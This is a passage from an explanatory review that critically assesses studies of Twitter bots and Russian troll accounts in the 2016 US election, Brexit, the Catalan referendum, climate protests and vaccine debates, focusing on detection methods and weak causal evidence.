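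The timing has a more ordinary explanation. No one can read an article and share it within seconds, so automated accounts, including those that only announce a site's new articles, will be prominent in the first seconds after almost any link appears. The sample also contains only stories that went viral, with no failed stories for comparison, so it cannot show that early sharing by bots caused them to go viral.

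**Targeting accounts with many followers.** Shao and colleagues divided the accounts that linked to the same 1,000 stories into three groups by bot score, and counted the followers of the users each group mentioned or replied to. Accounts in the highest-scoring group addressed users with more followers. One account mentioned Trump's handle in 19 tweets, each linking to the same false story that millions of illegal immigrants had voted. Shao and colleagues suggest that operators hoped a famous user would pass the story on, but the follower counts are not evidence that the famous users responded.

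People did most of the reposting, and they reposted articles from suspected bots almost as often as articles from other people. The number of human tweets linking to an article rose more than proportionally with the number of bot tweets, whereas for links to fact-checkers the two rose in proportion. Shao and colleagues interpret the difference as amplification by bots. But the same pattern would appear if some stories became popular with people for reasons unrelated to bots, while each bot posted every story a limited number of times.

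Finally, they simulated Twitter removing accounts from a network of 227,363 that had reposted such links before the election. Removing the most reposted accounts did the most to stop the links spreading, and those accounts were unlikely to be bots. Removing the accounts with the highest bot scores was the next best way to reduce the number of different articles in circulation. The simulation assumed that every link posted by a removed account would be lost, although other people might have shared the same article anyway.

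Neither study found good evidence that bots concentrated on the states that decided the election. Bessi and Ferrara found that tweets from suspected bots came disproportionately from the South and Midwest, especially Georgia. Shao and colleagues found more suspected bots than expected claiming to be in Montana, Maine and Wisconsin, but overall, suspected bots were somewhat less active in states with close races. Users enter their own profile locations, so bot operators can easily fake them.

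### Whether people or bots made false news spread

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) compared stories that fact-checkers had rated true with stories rated false, and found that the false ones spread faster and further. Bots spread both kinds at about the same rate, so the researchers attributed the difference to people, who were more likely to pass on the false stories.

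Shao and colleagues describe their results as complementary to those of Vosoughi and colleagues. They point out that fact-checkers check only a small share of what unreliable sites publish. They also argue that the Vosoughi study did not consider that bots can help a story by resharing links that people posted first.

The studies conflict less than they appear to because they address different questions. Vosoughi and colleagues examined why false stories spread more widely than true ones. Bots that share both equally cannot explain that difference, however many there are. Shao and colleagues examined who posted the links to unreliable sites. Bots could have posted a third of those links even if false news spread more widely because of human preferences.

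The studies disagree about whether bots favour falsehood. In the random sample drawn by Shao and colleagues, suspected bots posted 31% of the tweets linking to unreliable sites but only four of the 598 tweets linking to fact-checkers. Fact-checks are an odd substitute for true news, however, since most true stories come from ordinary newspapers and broadcasters. Shao and colleagues also report a preliminary analysis in which bots did not give mainstream media the same support, and they call for more work on the question.

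### Russian bots and Russian trolls

Public data could not show who ran any of these accounts, but Twitter had private records and searched them for links to Russia after the election. Twitter (2018) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in written answers that its review covered 1 September to 15 November 2016. The company looked for election content from automated accounts and from people working together, and counted the automated accounts linked to Russia separately from the trolls of the Internet Research Agency. Fortune (2017) reported the first counts, and Twitter (2018) increased them in a public update in January 2018.

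| | Automated accounts linked to Russia | Internet Research Agency accounts |
|---|---|---|
| First count, October 2017 | about 36,000 | over 2,700 |
| Updated count, January 2018 | 50,258 | 3,841 |
| Tweets | 1.4 million (first count) | 175,993 (updated count) |

The automated accounts were far more numerous and posted far more. People saw their 1.4 million tweets about 288 million times, according to Fortune, but Twitter said that these accounts supplied only a third of one per cent of the election-related tweets people saw. The updated total of 50,258 was about 0.016% of all Twitter accounts. Even if all of them were among Bessi and Ferrara's 400,000 bots, about seven in eight of those bots would have had no known link to Russia.

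Only about 8.4% of the trolls' tweets in the period, fewer than 15,000, were about the election. The trolls also cultivated American audiences on divisive subjects and posted about vaccines.

Twitter did not say who operated the automated accounts. It described them as originating in Russia, which does not establish that the Russian government ran them. It did name an organisation behind the troll accounts, but it got some of them wrong. It later added a footnote to its update saying that 228 of the 3,841 accounts, about 6%, were in fact linked to Venezuela. It also returned a few suspended accounts to legitimate users.

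### What the Russian trolls changed

Researchers have measured the effects of the trolls more directly than those of the bots, because Twitter gave them the names of the troll accounts. They could look for those accounts in the feeds of people who had also answered surveys.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, used a YouGov survey of 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter names. YouGov interviewed them in three waves between April and the end of October 2016, and asked them after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers also recorded which accounts each person followed and collected the 1.2 billion posts and reposts those accounts made in the eight months before election day. They searched these for posts by the accounts on Twitter's list. They counted a post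 as an exposure if it would have been available in a person's feed, since they could not tell whether the person had seen it.

By this measure, 63% of the respondents could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts, which Eady and colleagues scaled up to about 32 million American adults. But 1% of the respondents, or about 15 people, received 70% of all the exposures, and 10% received 98%. The total number of exposures implies that those 15 people averaged roughly 140 Russian posts a day in their feeds. In the last month of the campaign, the median respondent had no Russian posts and the average respondent had about four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

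Most of the Russian posts reached people through reposts by accounts they followed. The people who received the most already favored Trump. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

Eady and colleagues then tested whether the views of people with more exposure changed more. In April and October, respondents placed themselves, Clinton and Trump on a scale from 0 to 100 on eight issues, such as the border wall and tariffs on China. Comparing each person's answers in the two months removed the influence of any fixed trait that makes some people both more conservative and more exposed. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions, or in how far apart people thought the candidates were.

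A study can miss an effect because it is too small, so the researchers also calculated how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a size social scientists usually consider small.

Eady and colleagues' model also predicted that the observed exposure, compared with none at all, had moved respondents' votes 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. They compare this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, and write that 95% of their simulations gave a shift towards him of less than 0.7 points. They call Wisconsin his closest win, but Michigan was closer, at about 0.2 points. Wisconsin is still a fair comparison, because Clinton could not have won the election without taking it or a state that Trump won by more.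 Their interval does not quite support the figure of 0.7, since its upper end is just above the Wisconsin margin. Their conclusion still holds, because the estimate applies to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. A shift of 0.78 points among them would be only about 0.16 points across the whole adult population.

Exposure in the study was not random, so the result is a correlation, as Eady and colleagues stress. Because so few people received most of the posts, the estimates also depend heavily on a small number of committed Republicans. They are strong evidence that this campaign, as it actually reached people, changed little, but much weaker evidence about how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

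Fortune reported that Twitter's figure of 288 million views was for the 36,000 automated accounts, but Eady and colleagues cite it as views of the Russian troll accounts they studied. They call it "likely a large underestimate" because Twitter later lengthened its list. The error does not affect their results, because they counted exposures from their respondents' feeds.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, reached a similar conclusion with a weaker design. They reused a survey of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. YouGov had interviewed them in October and November 2017, a year after the election, for an experiment that paid some of them to follow a bot posting messages from the opposing party. Bail and colleagues accounted for that experiment in their analysis.

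Account names supplied by Twitter were used to identify respondents who had interacted with the trolls. Interaction meant liking or reposting a troll's tweet, following a troll, or having a friend who mentioned one. By that definition, 19% of the respondents had interacted with a troll at some point. Those most likely to have done so before the first survey already followed mostly accounts from their own side, had a strong interest in politics and used Twitter often.

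To estimate the effect, Bail and colleagues excluded everyone who had interacted with a troll before the first survey. They then compared the 44 people who first interacted with one between the two surveys with the 1,106 who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of six measures, including how warmly people felt about the other party, how liberal or conservative they were and how many political accounts they followed.

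With only 44 people in the group, a simple comparison of averages would have a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Bail and colleagues got the same result from larger groups based on looser definitions, but they say their data cannot show whether the trolls influenced the 2016 election.

### Bots in the Brexit referendum and the case for an effect

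Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021), in *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*, studied bots directly and found signs of influence in the American election and in the June 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union. They collected tweets containing "Brexit" from 24 May to 23 July, and tweets about the American election from 8 October to 8 December. They kept the 2.7 million Brexit tweets and 7.2 million election tweets whose hashtags or keywords clearly supported one side.

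The researchers used a set of rules instead of Botometer. They flagged an account as a potential bot for a given day if it posted unusually many tweets (the threshold was ten), at least five tweets between midnight and 6 a.m., or the same message repeatedly. These rules are transparent, but they can easily flag keen people. Someone who tweeted through a televised debate could pass ten tweets in an evening. For the Brexit referendum, the researchers also defined night by British time, so an American who tweeted about it after dinner could be flagged for tweeting at night.

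Gorodnichenko and colleagues found that tweets about the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election spread and faded within an hour or two. People tweeted more after bots did, particularly when they already agreed with the bots. Leave supporters responded more strongly than Remain supporters to tweets from pro-Leave bots, and Trump supporters tweeted more after pro-Trump bots had been active. Positive or negative messages tended to draw replies in the same tone. The researchers conclude that bots could increase polarisation.

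When Gorodnichenko and colleagues released the paper in 2018, they wrote in the abstract that bots "have a tangible effect" on human tweeting and could contribute to the outcomes of the votes. In the version published in 2021, they say only that their findings are consistent with such an effect, and they removed the claim about outcomes from the abstract. They also acknowledge that observational data from the two votes cannot establish causes.

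The influence of bots on people is hard to measure, mainly because both react to the same news. If a candidate says something outrageous on television, bots may tweet about it within seconds and supporters within minutes. The supporters' tweets would follow the bots' tweets even if no supporter had seen one. Bot detection also misclassifies some people as bots, so some of the apparent influence of bots on people may be the influence of very active people on less active ones.

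The three studies appear to contradict each other, but they measured different things.

| Study | Accounts | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eady and colleagues | Russian trolls, from Twitter's list | Survey answers and votes of 1,496 people, April to November 2016 | No meaningful change |
| Bail and colleagues | Russian trolls, from Twitter's list | Survey answers and Twitter habits of 1,239 people, late 2017 | No significant change |
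| Gorodnichenko and colleagues | Suspected bots of any origin, from rules of thumb | Human tweets about Brexit and the US election, 2016 | People tweeted more after bots on their own side |

The trolls were a small, known group with a single employer. The suspected bots were a larger group with many operators and uncertain membership, so a null result for the trolls leaves open whether bots in general had an effect. The outcomes the studies measured differ even more. Tweeting is much easier to change than votes or opinions on immigration or tariffs, and Gorodnichenko and colleagues found that it changed mostly among people who already agreed with the bots. Eady and colleagues review decades of research that found very small effects of ordinary campaign advertising on votes and opinions. If a pro-Trump bot prompted a Trump supporter to post three more tweets, Gorodnichenko and colleagues would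 record an effect, but a survey of that supporter's vote would show no change.

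## The Catalan referendum of 2017 and the Extinction Rebellion protests of 2019

On 1 October 2017 the Catalan government held a referendum on independence from Spain. The Spanish government had tried to stop the vote, and police used force against people who turned out for it. A year later the yellow vests, a French movement for economic justice, began protesting, and in 2019 the climate group Extinction Rebellion protested in several countries. Researchers found suspected bots in the Twitter debates about all three. Unlike the accounts behind the hashtag flooding in Russia, these mostly reposted, mentioned and answered other users, so researchers asked who those users were and whether contact with a bot changed them.

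### Bots at the edge of the Catalan debate

Massimo Stella, Emilio Ferrara and Manlio De Domenico studied the referendum in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*. Ferrara had also co-written the estimate of 400,000 bots in the 2016 American election. From 22 September to 3 October 2017, the three researchers collected about 3.6 million tweets from 523,000 users, using seven general search terms such as #Catalunya, #1O (for 1 October) and #votarem ("we will vote").

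The researchers classified accounts as bots or humans using ten items of metadata, which are facts about the account rather than the text of its posts. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs such facts to reach a yes or no answer, on accounts that earlier projects had labelled. In tests on labelled accounts, the model caught 99% of bots and recognised 88% of humans. It classified nearly a third of the users in the Catalan dataset as bots, and those accounts posted 23.6% of the tweets and 38.8% of the replies.

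Since the model wrongly flags 12% of humans, a measured share of a third means a true share of about a quarter.

Stella and colleagues took the high share of replies as a sign that bots preferred to answer people directly. But of the interactions that bots aimed at humans, 74% were reposts and 25% were mentions, which leaves only about 1% for replies.

To measure position in the network, the researchers kept only strong links, in which one user had reposted another and had also replied to or mentioned them. This left a core of about 12,000 users, about 2% of the total. They divided the core into two groups of about 6,300 users each, using the split that cut the fewest links. The first group's hashtags showed that it supported independence, and the researchers inferred that the second opposed it.

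They then calculated each user's PageRank, a measure of centrality that Google developed to rank web pages. An account's PageRank is the chance of finding someone there if they keep moving from one account to another that it has reposted, mentioned or answered, with an occasional jump to a random account. The average for humans was 1.8 times the average for bots, so the researchers placed bots at the periphery of the debate.

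The model flagged 18% of the independence supporters in the core and 12% of their opponents as bots. False positives alone could account for the 12%. If the error rate was the same among independence supporters, about 7% of them would actually be bots. Much of what the researchers observed about bots in the core may therefore describe people.

Stella and colleagues also argued that bots targeted influential people. Bots and humans tended to repost and mention the same users most (a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the links at random while keeping each user's number of links. This test rules out chance, but the pattern could still arise without any strategy. Politicians and newspapers attract reposts from everybody, so bots that repost popular tweets, or people whom the model mislabelled as bots, would produce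 it too.

### Whether the bots inflamed independence supporters

The paper's strongest claim is that bots bombarded independence supporters with violent content and so worsened the conflict. Part of the evidence comes from a program that scored the sentiment of tweets. Interactions between people and from bots to people were both negative on average among independence supporters, and both positive among their opponents. Across the whole collection, the sentiment of interactions between people was positive until 30 September, fell sharply in the early hours of referendum day, reached its lowest point around midday and then recovered. The sentiment of bots' interactions with people fell in the same way.

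This pattern suggests that the bots repeated the mood around them. The researchers sorted 2,413 tweets by hand and found that bots had mainly passed on news headlines from prominent accounts. They attribute the darkening mood to the violence on the day of the vote. Bots that repost in the same tone as everyone else add to the number of negative tweets but do not make the debate more negative on average.

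The other evidence comes from hashtags, which Stella and colleagues linked whenever two appeared in the same tweet. Independence supporters' tweets connected freedom and independence with fighting, shame, dictatorship and police violence, but their opponents' tweets did not. In the text, the researchers attribute these negative associations entirely to bots. In the caption to their chart, however, they attribute only the hashtags around #sonunesbesties ("they are beasts") to bots alone and say that humans contributed to the rest.

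"Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems" did not measure exposure, despite its title. A repost mainly shows a tweet to the followers of the account that reposted it, and the researchers did not estimate how many of those followers were real people or saw the tweet. Accounts at the edge of a network may have had few readers. The paper is fair evidence that many automated or very active accounts passed on angry material during the referendum, but weak evidence that they caused independence supporters to see much more of it.

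### Verified accounts in Catalonia and the yellow vest protests

González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, compared the Catalan referendum with the French yellow vest protests. They collected tweets about Catalonia from about 630,000 users, and tweets about the yellow vests, posted between mid-November and late December 2018, from about 880,000. A new detector classified about four in ten accounts in each debate as bots.

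They then separated out the suspected bots that Twitter had verified, which at the time meant that the company recognised them as authentic and of public interest. The Catalan data contained 2,958 of these and the French data 4,117, less than 1% of all accounts. They included news organisations, journalists and public figures. The 2018 paper sorted accounts only into bots and humans, so it could have counted a newspaper that posts its headlines automatically as a bot.

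González-Bailón and De Domenico measured an account's centrality by the number of reposts it received. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the labels "verified", "bot" and "human" among the accounts many times. Verified accounts received far more reposts than in the shuffled data. Unverified bots reposted others more than expected but did not receive a matching number in return. The gap between verified accounts and bots remained after they allowed for the numbers of followers, accounts followed and reposts made.

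They also tested whether bots had changed which news people saw by comparing audience figures for news websites in France and Spain with the outlets' reposts on Twitter. The most visited sites were not the most reposted. Outlets that did better on Twitter than on the web had more bots reposting them, but they also had more humans reposting them, and the link disappeared when the researchers measured bots as a share of all the accounts reposting an outlet. Humans contributed at least as much as bots to the gap between an outlet's popularity on Twitter and on the web.

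Both papers found that bots were not the most prominent accounts. The second also found that the prominent accounts were mostly verified, so it gives less reason than the first to think that bots steered the debate. It did not test the claim about inflammatory content, because it did not divide users into supporters and opponents of independence.

Humans were 1.8 times more central than bots in the first paper, but unverified bots were slightly more central than ordinary humans in the second. The choice of network is a more likely explanation for this reversal than the separation of verified accounts from bots. The first study covered only a core of 12,000 committed users, while the second covered the wider repost network, where many people post once or twice and are never reposted, so an account that posts all day will easily exceed the average. Separating verified accounts cannot explain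 the reversal, because removing popular accounts should have made the remaining bots look less central. The two studies also used different detectors, so they did not label the same accounts as bots.

González-Bailón and De Domenico warn that their detector may do worse on accounts unlike those it was trained on. They add that bots could still hijack a hashtag or manipulate a ranking algorithm without becoming central. The bots in the Russian flood, for example, did not need a central position in the network. Unverified bots were numerous and exchanged many reposts with humans, so some people may have seen a lot of bot material, but the data could not show whether it changed their opinions.

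### The Iranian protests of 2017 and 2018

Anti-government protests spread to more than 80 Iranian cities at the turn of 2018. Thieltges, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter*, collected 899,745 tweets containing the word "Iran" during 24 hours on 30 and 31 December 2017. They looked for four warning signs:

- the tweet came from an app that people often use for automation;
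- the account had more than 100 followers and followed about as many accounts as followed it;
- the account posted more than 165 tweets a day, which put it among the most active 5%;
- the text duplicated another tweet without being a repost.

A tweet counted as suspicious if it showed at least one sign, and it was attributed to a bot if it showed at least two. Verified accounts were never classed as bots. By these rules, 13.1% of the tweets were suspicious, including the 1.1% attributed to bots.

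Gallwitz and Kreil consider rules of this kind crude, and the results partly support that view. Of the 20 most active accounts that Thieltges and colleagues classified as bots, 12 had posted through Twitter's own phone apps or website, and only one described itself as a bot. Some bot operators run accounts from phones, but several of these accounts may have belonged to people who tweeted constantly.

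The bots' tweets were more negative than humans' tweets, with an average score of -0.094 compared with -0.049. Thieltges and colleagues concluded that bots had a detectable effect on the atmosphere of the debate. However, the scoring relied on an English dictionary, and humans used more Persian words than bots did. If tweets in Persian scored as neutral, humans would have seemed less negative than they were. The researchers acknowledged that they had not examined whether people who read the bots' tweets became more negative.

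### Was half the Extinction Rebellion debate automated?

Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, tried to follow people who had interacted with bots. They collected 201,010 tweets about Extinction Rebellion and related climate protests from 18 November to 10 December 2019. They classified an account as a bot if Botometer gave it a complete automation probability of at least 0.65 and at least one of their own three models agreed. By this rule, 44,121 of the 93,499 accounts they classified were bots, which is 47%, although the paper reports 48%.

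Other studies found very different shares of bots in debates about protest. The most cautious of them, *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!* (Graells-Garrido and Baeza-Yates, 2022), examined Chile's 2020 referendum on a new constitution, which followed mass unrest the year before. The study counted accounts as bots only if they behaved unusually, had joined Twitter after the study began and had more than four digits in their usernames.

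| Debate | How researchers identified bots | Bot share |
|---|---|---|
| Catalonia, 2017 (Stella and colleagues) | Model based on account metadata | Nearly a third of users |
| Catalonia, 2017 (González-Bailón and De Domenico) | A different trained model | About 40% of accounts, excluding verified ones |
| Yellow vests, 2018 | The same model | About 40% of accounts, excluding verified ones |
| Iran, 2017 | At least two of four warning signs | 1.1% of tweets |
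| Extinction Rebellion, 2019 | Botometer plus at least one other model | 47% of accounts |
| Chile, 2020 | Unusual behaviour, recent account and digits in the name | 0.66% of accounts |

These debates surely differed in how many bots they attracted, but probably not by a factor of 70. The Chilean rule misses any bot more than a few months old, and Graells-Garrido describes the result as a possible lower bound. The high shares are probably overestimates, since 47% would mean that a debate about climate protests attracted bots at three times the 15% rate that Botometer assumes.

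The result also depends heavily on the threshold. In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, bots' share of all posts was 57% at a threshold of 0.50, 45% at 0.65, 33% at 0.75 and 11% at 0.80.

The steep fall at the end suggests that some of the bots may have been popular accounts rather than obscure automated ones. At a threshold of 0.75, people's reposts of bots made up 26% of all posts in the collection. At 0.80 they made up 3.5%, a difference of about 40,000 reposts. The likeliest explanation is that a few very popular accounts scored between 0.75 and 0.80. The same supplement shows that, when protesters interrupted the Harvard–Yale football game on 23 November, 87% of the posts in the resulting burst were people reposting bots. News organisations and well-known commentators often attract reposts on that scale,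 but obscure automated accounts seldom do.

Requiring two methods to agree should reduce false positives, but only if the methods make different mistakes. Both methods were trained on public collections of labelled accounts. Li and colleagues trained their own models on eight such collections, including TwiBot-20. Graells-Garrido searched TwiBot-20 for accounts from the Chilean debate and found only two, a legitimate media outlet and a politician, both labelled as bots. Li and colleagues also report that their models did well in an independent test on bots from the 2018 American midterm elections, but their list of training data includes a collection called midterm-2018, so the test may not have been independent.

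Li and colleagues also missed some bots because they collected the tweets three years after the protests, when Twitter had already suspended some accounts. One of the missing accounts was @xr_bot, an automated account that Extinction Rebellion activists ran.

### Who led whom when the debate flared up

Tweets about four topics in the Extinction Rebellion data surged and subsided within hours. For each burst, Li and colleagues tested whether the number of tweets from bots predicted the number from humans in the following half hour, and the reverse. Bot activity predicted human activity in three of the four bursts, and in two of those it did so significantly better than human activity predicted bot activity. But human sentiment predicted bot sentiment in three bursts, while bot sentiment predicted human sentiment in only one.

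The preprint had reported almost the opposite about sentiment. In a different statistical test on the same bursts, bots' sentiment predicted humans' in three of the four. The finding is not secure, because its direction changes with the choice of test, and the journal version no longer claims that bots drove the sentiment of the debate.

The finding about activity has weaknesses too. One burst lasted two hours at most, and the researchers counted tweets in five-minute intervals, so they had no more than about 24 readings for it. They tried to remove the effect of news by including reposts of eleven media organisations, but only one, CNN, was American, even though one burst concerned the Harvard–Yale game and another concerned American party politics. As in the 2016 votes, bots and people may simply have reacted to the same reports.

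### Before and after a reply to a bot

For the main test, Li and colleagues looked for people who had replied to or quoted a bot. Seeing a bot's tweet did not count, since they assumed nearly everyone had seen one. For each of these people, they looked for similar users who had joined the debate without direct contact with a bot. They judged similarity by ten profile figures, such as follower count, post count and how fast the account had grown. After dropping inactive users, they had 303 people who had replied to a bot and 184 matched users. They compared the 30 days before each person's first contact with the 30 days after.

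The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect of the bots by subtracting the change in the matched users from the change over the same period in the people who had met a bot. If activists became gloomier in December for other reasons, a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute that change to the bots. The method is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the bots, which statisticians call the assumption of parallel trends.

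Li and colleagues found that sentiment fell after contact with a bot of any type. The preprint's supplement gives the model's coefficients, which can be used to calculate each group's average sentiment on a scale from -1 to 1.

| | 30 days before | 30 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who replied to a bot | -0.022 | -0.039 | -0.017 |
| Matched users | -0.121 | -0.026 | +0.095 |
| Estimated effect of the bot | | | -0.112 |

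The people who had replied to a bot hardly changed. Most of the estimated fall comes from the matched users, who became more positive. This would still be an effect of the bots if the people who replied to them would otherwise have become more positive by the same amount, but there is little reason to expect that. The matched users began the period much more negative, so they had more room to recover, and the two groups ended almost level.

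The estimate hardly varied with the bot threshold, but it could still reflect a poor comparison. Li and colleagues tested whether the two groups' trends had differed before the contact and got a p-value of 0.076 for sentiment. That is just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for detecting a difference, and a test on a sample of this size could easily miss a real one.

The researchers separated "astroturf" bots, which resemble hand-labelled political bots, from all others, such as spammers and fake followers. People tweeted more after replying to an astroturf bot and less after replying to another kind, but according to the preprint, both results depended on the threshold. The table gives the change relative to matched users, before the researchers adjusted for other factors.

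| Bot threshold | After contact with an astroturf bot | After contact with another bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | +92% | -6% (not significant) |
| 0.70 | +40% | -31% |
| 0.75 | +8% (not significant) | -28% |

Only the 0.70 threshold gives a significant result for both types. The effect for astroturf bots nearly disappeared as the researchers removed doubtful cases, although the sample also shrank. If these bots really provoked people into tweeting more, the effect should have grown clearer or at least stayed the same.

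Li and colleagues also used ChatGPT to classify people as supporters, opponents or neutral users based on their tweets. Relative to matched users, sentiment fell most among neutral users, which the researchers took as a sign that bots may target people whose opinions can change. The preprint's analysis of neutral users has 3,240 daily observations, equivalent to 54 people over 60 days, with both groups combined. Again, users who had met a bot became slightly more positive, while the matched users improved much more. The results for supporters and opponents changed with the threshold, with only supporters affected at 0.65 and only opponents at 0.75.

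People who had replied to a bot were about as likely as the matched users to change their view of the protests. About 7% of them switched sides, compared with 6% of the matched users, and 9% moved towards neutrality, compared with 10%. This agrees with the studies of the Russian trolls, which found no meaningful change in political opinions. Those studies used surveys, whereas here ChatGPT inferred opinions from tweets and would miss any change that people did not express.

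### Whether people who reply to bots are different

Li and colleagues matched users by the size and growth of their accounts, but not by their earlier behaviour in the debate. Users who later replied to a bot were already tweeting about a third less than the matched users, and were less negative, before their first contact with one. The two groups' locations also differed significantly, so the journal version controls for location.

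People also choose when to reply. They tend to answer a stranger when something has annoyed or interested them, often during a heated week, and their next few tweets may be angrier for that reason alone. The matched users had not interacted directly with bots, but they may not have replied to anyone, so the study cannot separate the effect of a bot from the effect of getting into an argument. A better comparison group would have been people who had replied to a human in the same discussions. This matters more because of the doubts about the bot labels, since some of the 303 had probably argued with a person.

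The researchers' statistics may also make the results look more certain than they are. The model they describe treats each day as a separate observation, although up to 60 of the days belong to the same person and people's moods persist. The data therefore cover a few hundred people rather than thousands of independent cases. The researchers list unmeasured differences between the groups as a limitation and urge caution about cause and effect.

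Li and colleagues argue that small effects add up to a profound influence because there are so many bots. They estimate that about two encounters with a bot produce one extra tweet. But they found only 506 people who had replied to or quoted a bot, about 1% of the 49,378 accounts they classified as human. Their experiment does not measure the effect on the other 99%, who may still have seen bots' tweets.

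## The vaccine debate on Twitter, 2014 to 2019

Researchers looked for bots in health debates as well as political ones. *Social-Cyber Maneuvers During the COVID-19 Vaccine Initial Rollout* lists e-cigarettes, diets and medicines as subjects on which bots had spread misinformation, and other researchers reported bots in discussions of cannabis. In 2018 Jon-Patrick Allem and Emilio Ferrara asked in the *American Journal of Public Health* whether social bots could threaten public health. Their definition, as quoted by Gallwitz and Kreil, covers automated accounts that resemble ordinary users and promote particular ideas or products. A claim that cannabis cures an illness may be more persuasive if it seems to come from many satisfied customers than if it appears in an advertisement.

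Most of the later work on that question concerned vaccines. In 2015 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, challenged teams of researchers to find "influence bots" in a set of vaccine tweets. According to Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues (2018), the teams found networks designed to spread vaccine misinformation, but public health researchers largely overlooked the result. Their study, *Weaponized Health Communication*, brought the subject into the news.

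### Trolls, spammers and bots in the vaccine tweets

Broniatowski and colleagues studied which kinds of account posted about vaccines, and which side they took. They used 1,793,690 tweets from July 2014 to September 2017, some from a random 1% sample of all tweets and the rest from a stream of tweets containing vaccine keywords.

They analysed these in two ways. First, they took seven public lists of accounts that others had already identified as bots or trolls. They compared these accounts' tweets with an equal number of random tweets from the same period, counting how many in each group contained "vax" or "vacc". Second, they drew a random sample from the vaccine stream and scored the accounts with Botometer. They treated accounts below 20% as very likely human and those above 80% as very likely bots, and left the rest unclassified.

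One of the lists consisted of "content polluters", accounts that spread malware, unsolicited advertising and other disruptive material.

| Accounts | How the researchers identified them | What they posted about vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Russian trolls | Public lists | More than the average user, about equally for and against |
| Sophisticated bots | Public lists | More than the average user, about equally for and against |
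| Content polluters | Public list | More than the average user; anti-vaccine messages 75% more often than the average non-bot |
| Easily recognised spambots | Public lists | Anti-vaccine messages less often than non-bots |
| Very likely bots | Botometer score above 80% | Mostly neutral messages |
| Very likely humans | Botometer score below 20% | Fewer polarised and anti-vaccine messages than the unclassified accounts |
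| Unclassified | Middling score or none | The most anti-vaccine messages |

The obvious bots were therefore not the ones attacking vaccines. Broniatowski and colleagues suggest that such bots mostly share news and would not be believable as worried parents.

They offer two explanations for the content polluters. Opponents of vaccines may have been using bot networks built for marketing, or spammers may have posted anti-vaccine claims to get people to click on advertisements and infected links. The polluters seldom mentioned the diseases that vaccines prevent, which fits either explanation. The 75% figure is better evidence about spammers than about bots, because it is unclear how many of the polluters were automated. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that the researchers who compiled the list from accounts active in 2009 and 2010 never claimed that the accounts were bots.

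These comparisons used far fewer than 1.8 million tweets, as David Gorski, a surgeon who has long written about the anti-vaccine movement, pointed out on his blog Respectful Insolence in *Are Russian bots being used to sow division over vaccines?* (2018). The comparison of known bots and trolls used 899 tweets, and the sample scored with Botometer contained 9,985.

Botometer also left 93% of the tweets in that sample unclassified, because the accounts that posted them had middling or missing scores. The findings about very likely bots and very likely humans therefore rest on about 700 tweets. In their introduction, Broniatowski and colleagues describe the unclassified accounts as ones that "exhibit malicious behaviors". Their data support only the more cautious statement in their discussion, that they cannot claim even most of these accounts were malicious. There they only speculate that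 the group contained an unusual number of trolls, cyborgs and advanced bots.

Gorski thought the middling scores had a simpler explanation, since some anti-vaccine campaigners tweet so much that a detector could easily score them as partly bot-like. Broniatowski and colleagues found that the unclassified accounts posted more tweets each, especially anti-vaccine ones. One would expect this of both devoted campaigners and cyborgs, and the scores cannot separate the two.

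### #VaccinateUS and the argument from false balance

The study's best evidence of a deliberate campaign came from tweets by trolls. Only accounts belonging to the Internet Research Agency used the hashtag #VaccinateUS. Broniatowski and colleagues read 253 tweets with the hashtag (MedCity News, 2018) and classed 43% as pro-vaccine, 38% as anti-vaccine and 19% as neutral (Healio, 2018). This mix was unusual, because people who start a hashtag about vaccines normally take one side.

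The anti-vaccine tweets invoked religious freedom and the Constitution, or alleged that the government kept a secret database of children harmed by vaccines. One blamed the Illuminati. Broniatowski was struck by a tweet claiming that only the elite got clean vaccines, since vaccine opponents usually say that vaccines endanger everybody. Gorski thought this less strange than it looked, because American campaigners had already brought race into their arguments, for example by claiming that officials had hidden a link between the measles vaccine and autism in African-American boys.

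Broniatowski and colleagues infer that the trolls argued both sides to create a false balance. Surveys show that most Americans think vaccines work. People who keep seeing equal numbers of posts for and against vaccines may conclude that scientists disagree about them, and earlier research had linked exposure to such debate with lower confidence in vaccination. A troll who argued only against vaccines would be easier to dismiss. The Internet Research Agency had also taken both sides on other divisive subjects.

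The researchers therefore warned that a doctor who argues with a troll may make the troll's side look respectable, which they called "feeding the trolls". They also suggested that if bots and trolls try to post equal numbers on each side, giving them less pro-vaccine material to copy might reduce their anti-vaccine posts. That advice depends entirely on the inference about motive, which has several weaknesses.

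The researchers inferred the accounts' purpose from the posts and had no instructions to staff or other internal records. Broniatowski told KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, only that he had a "very strong suspicion" that the accounts were trying to generate discord.

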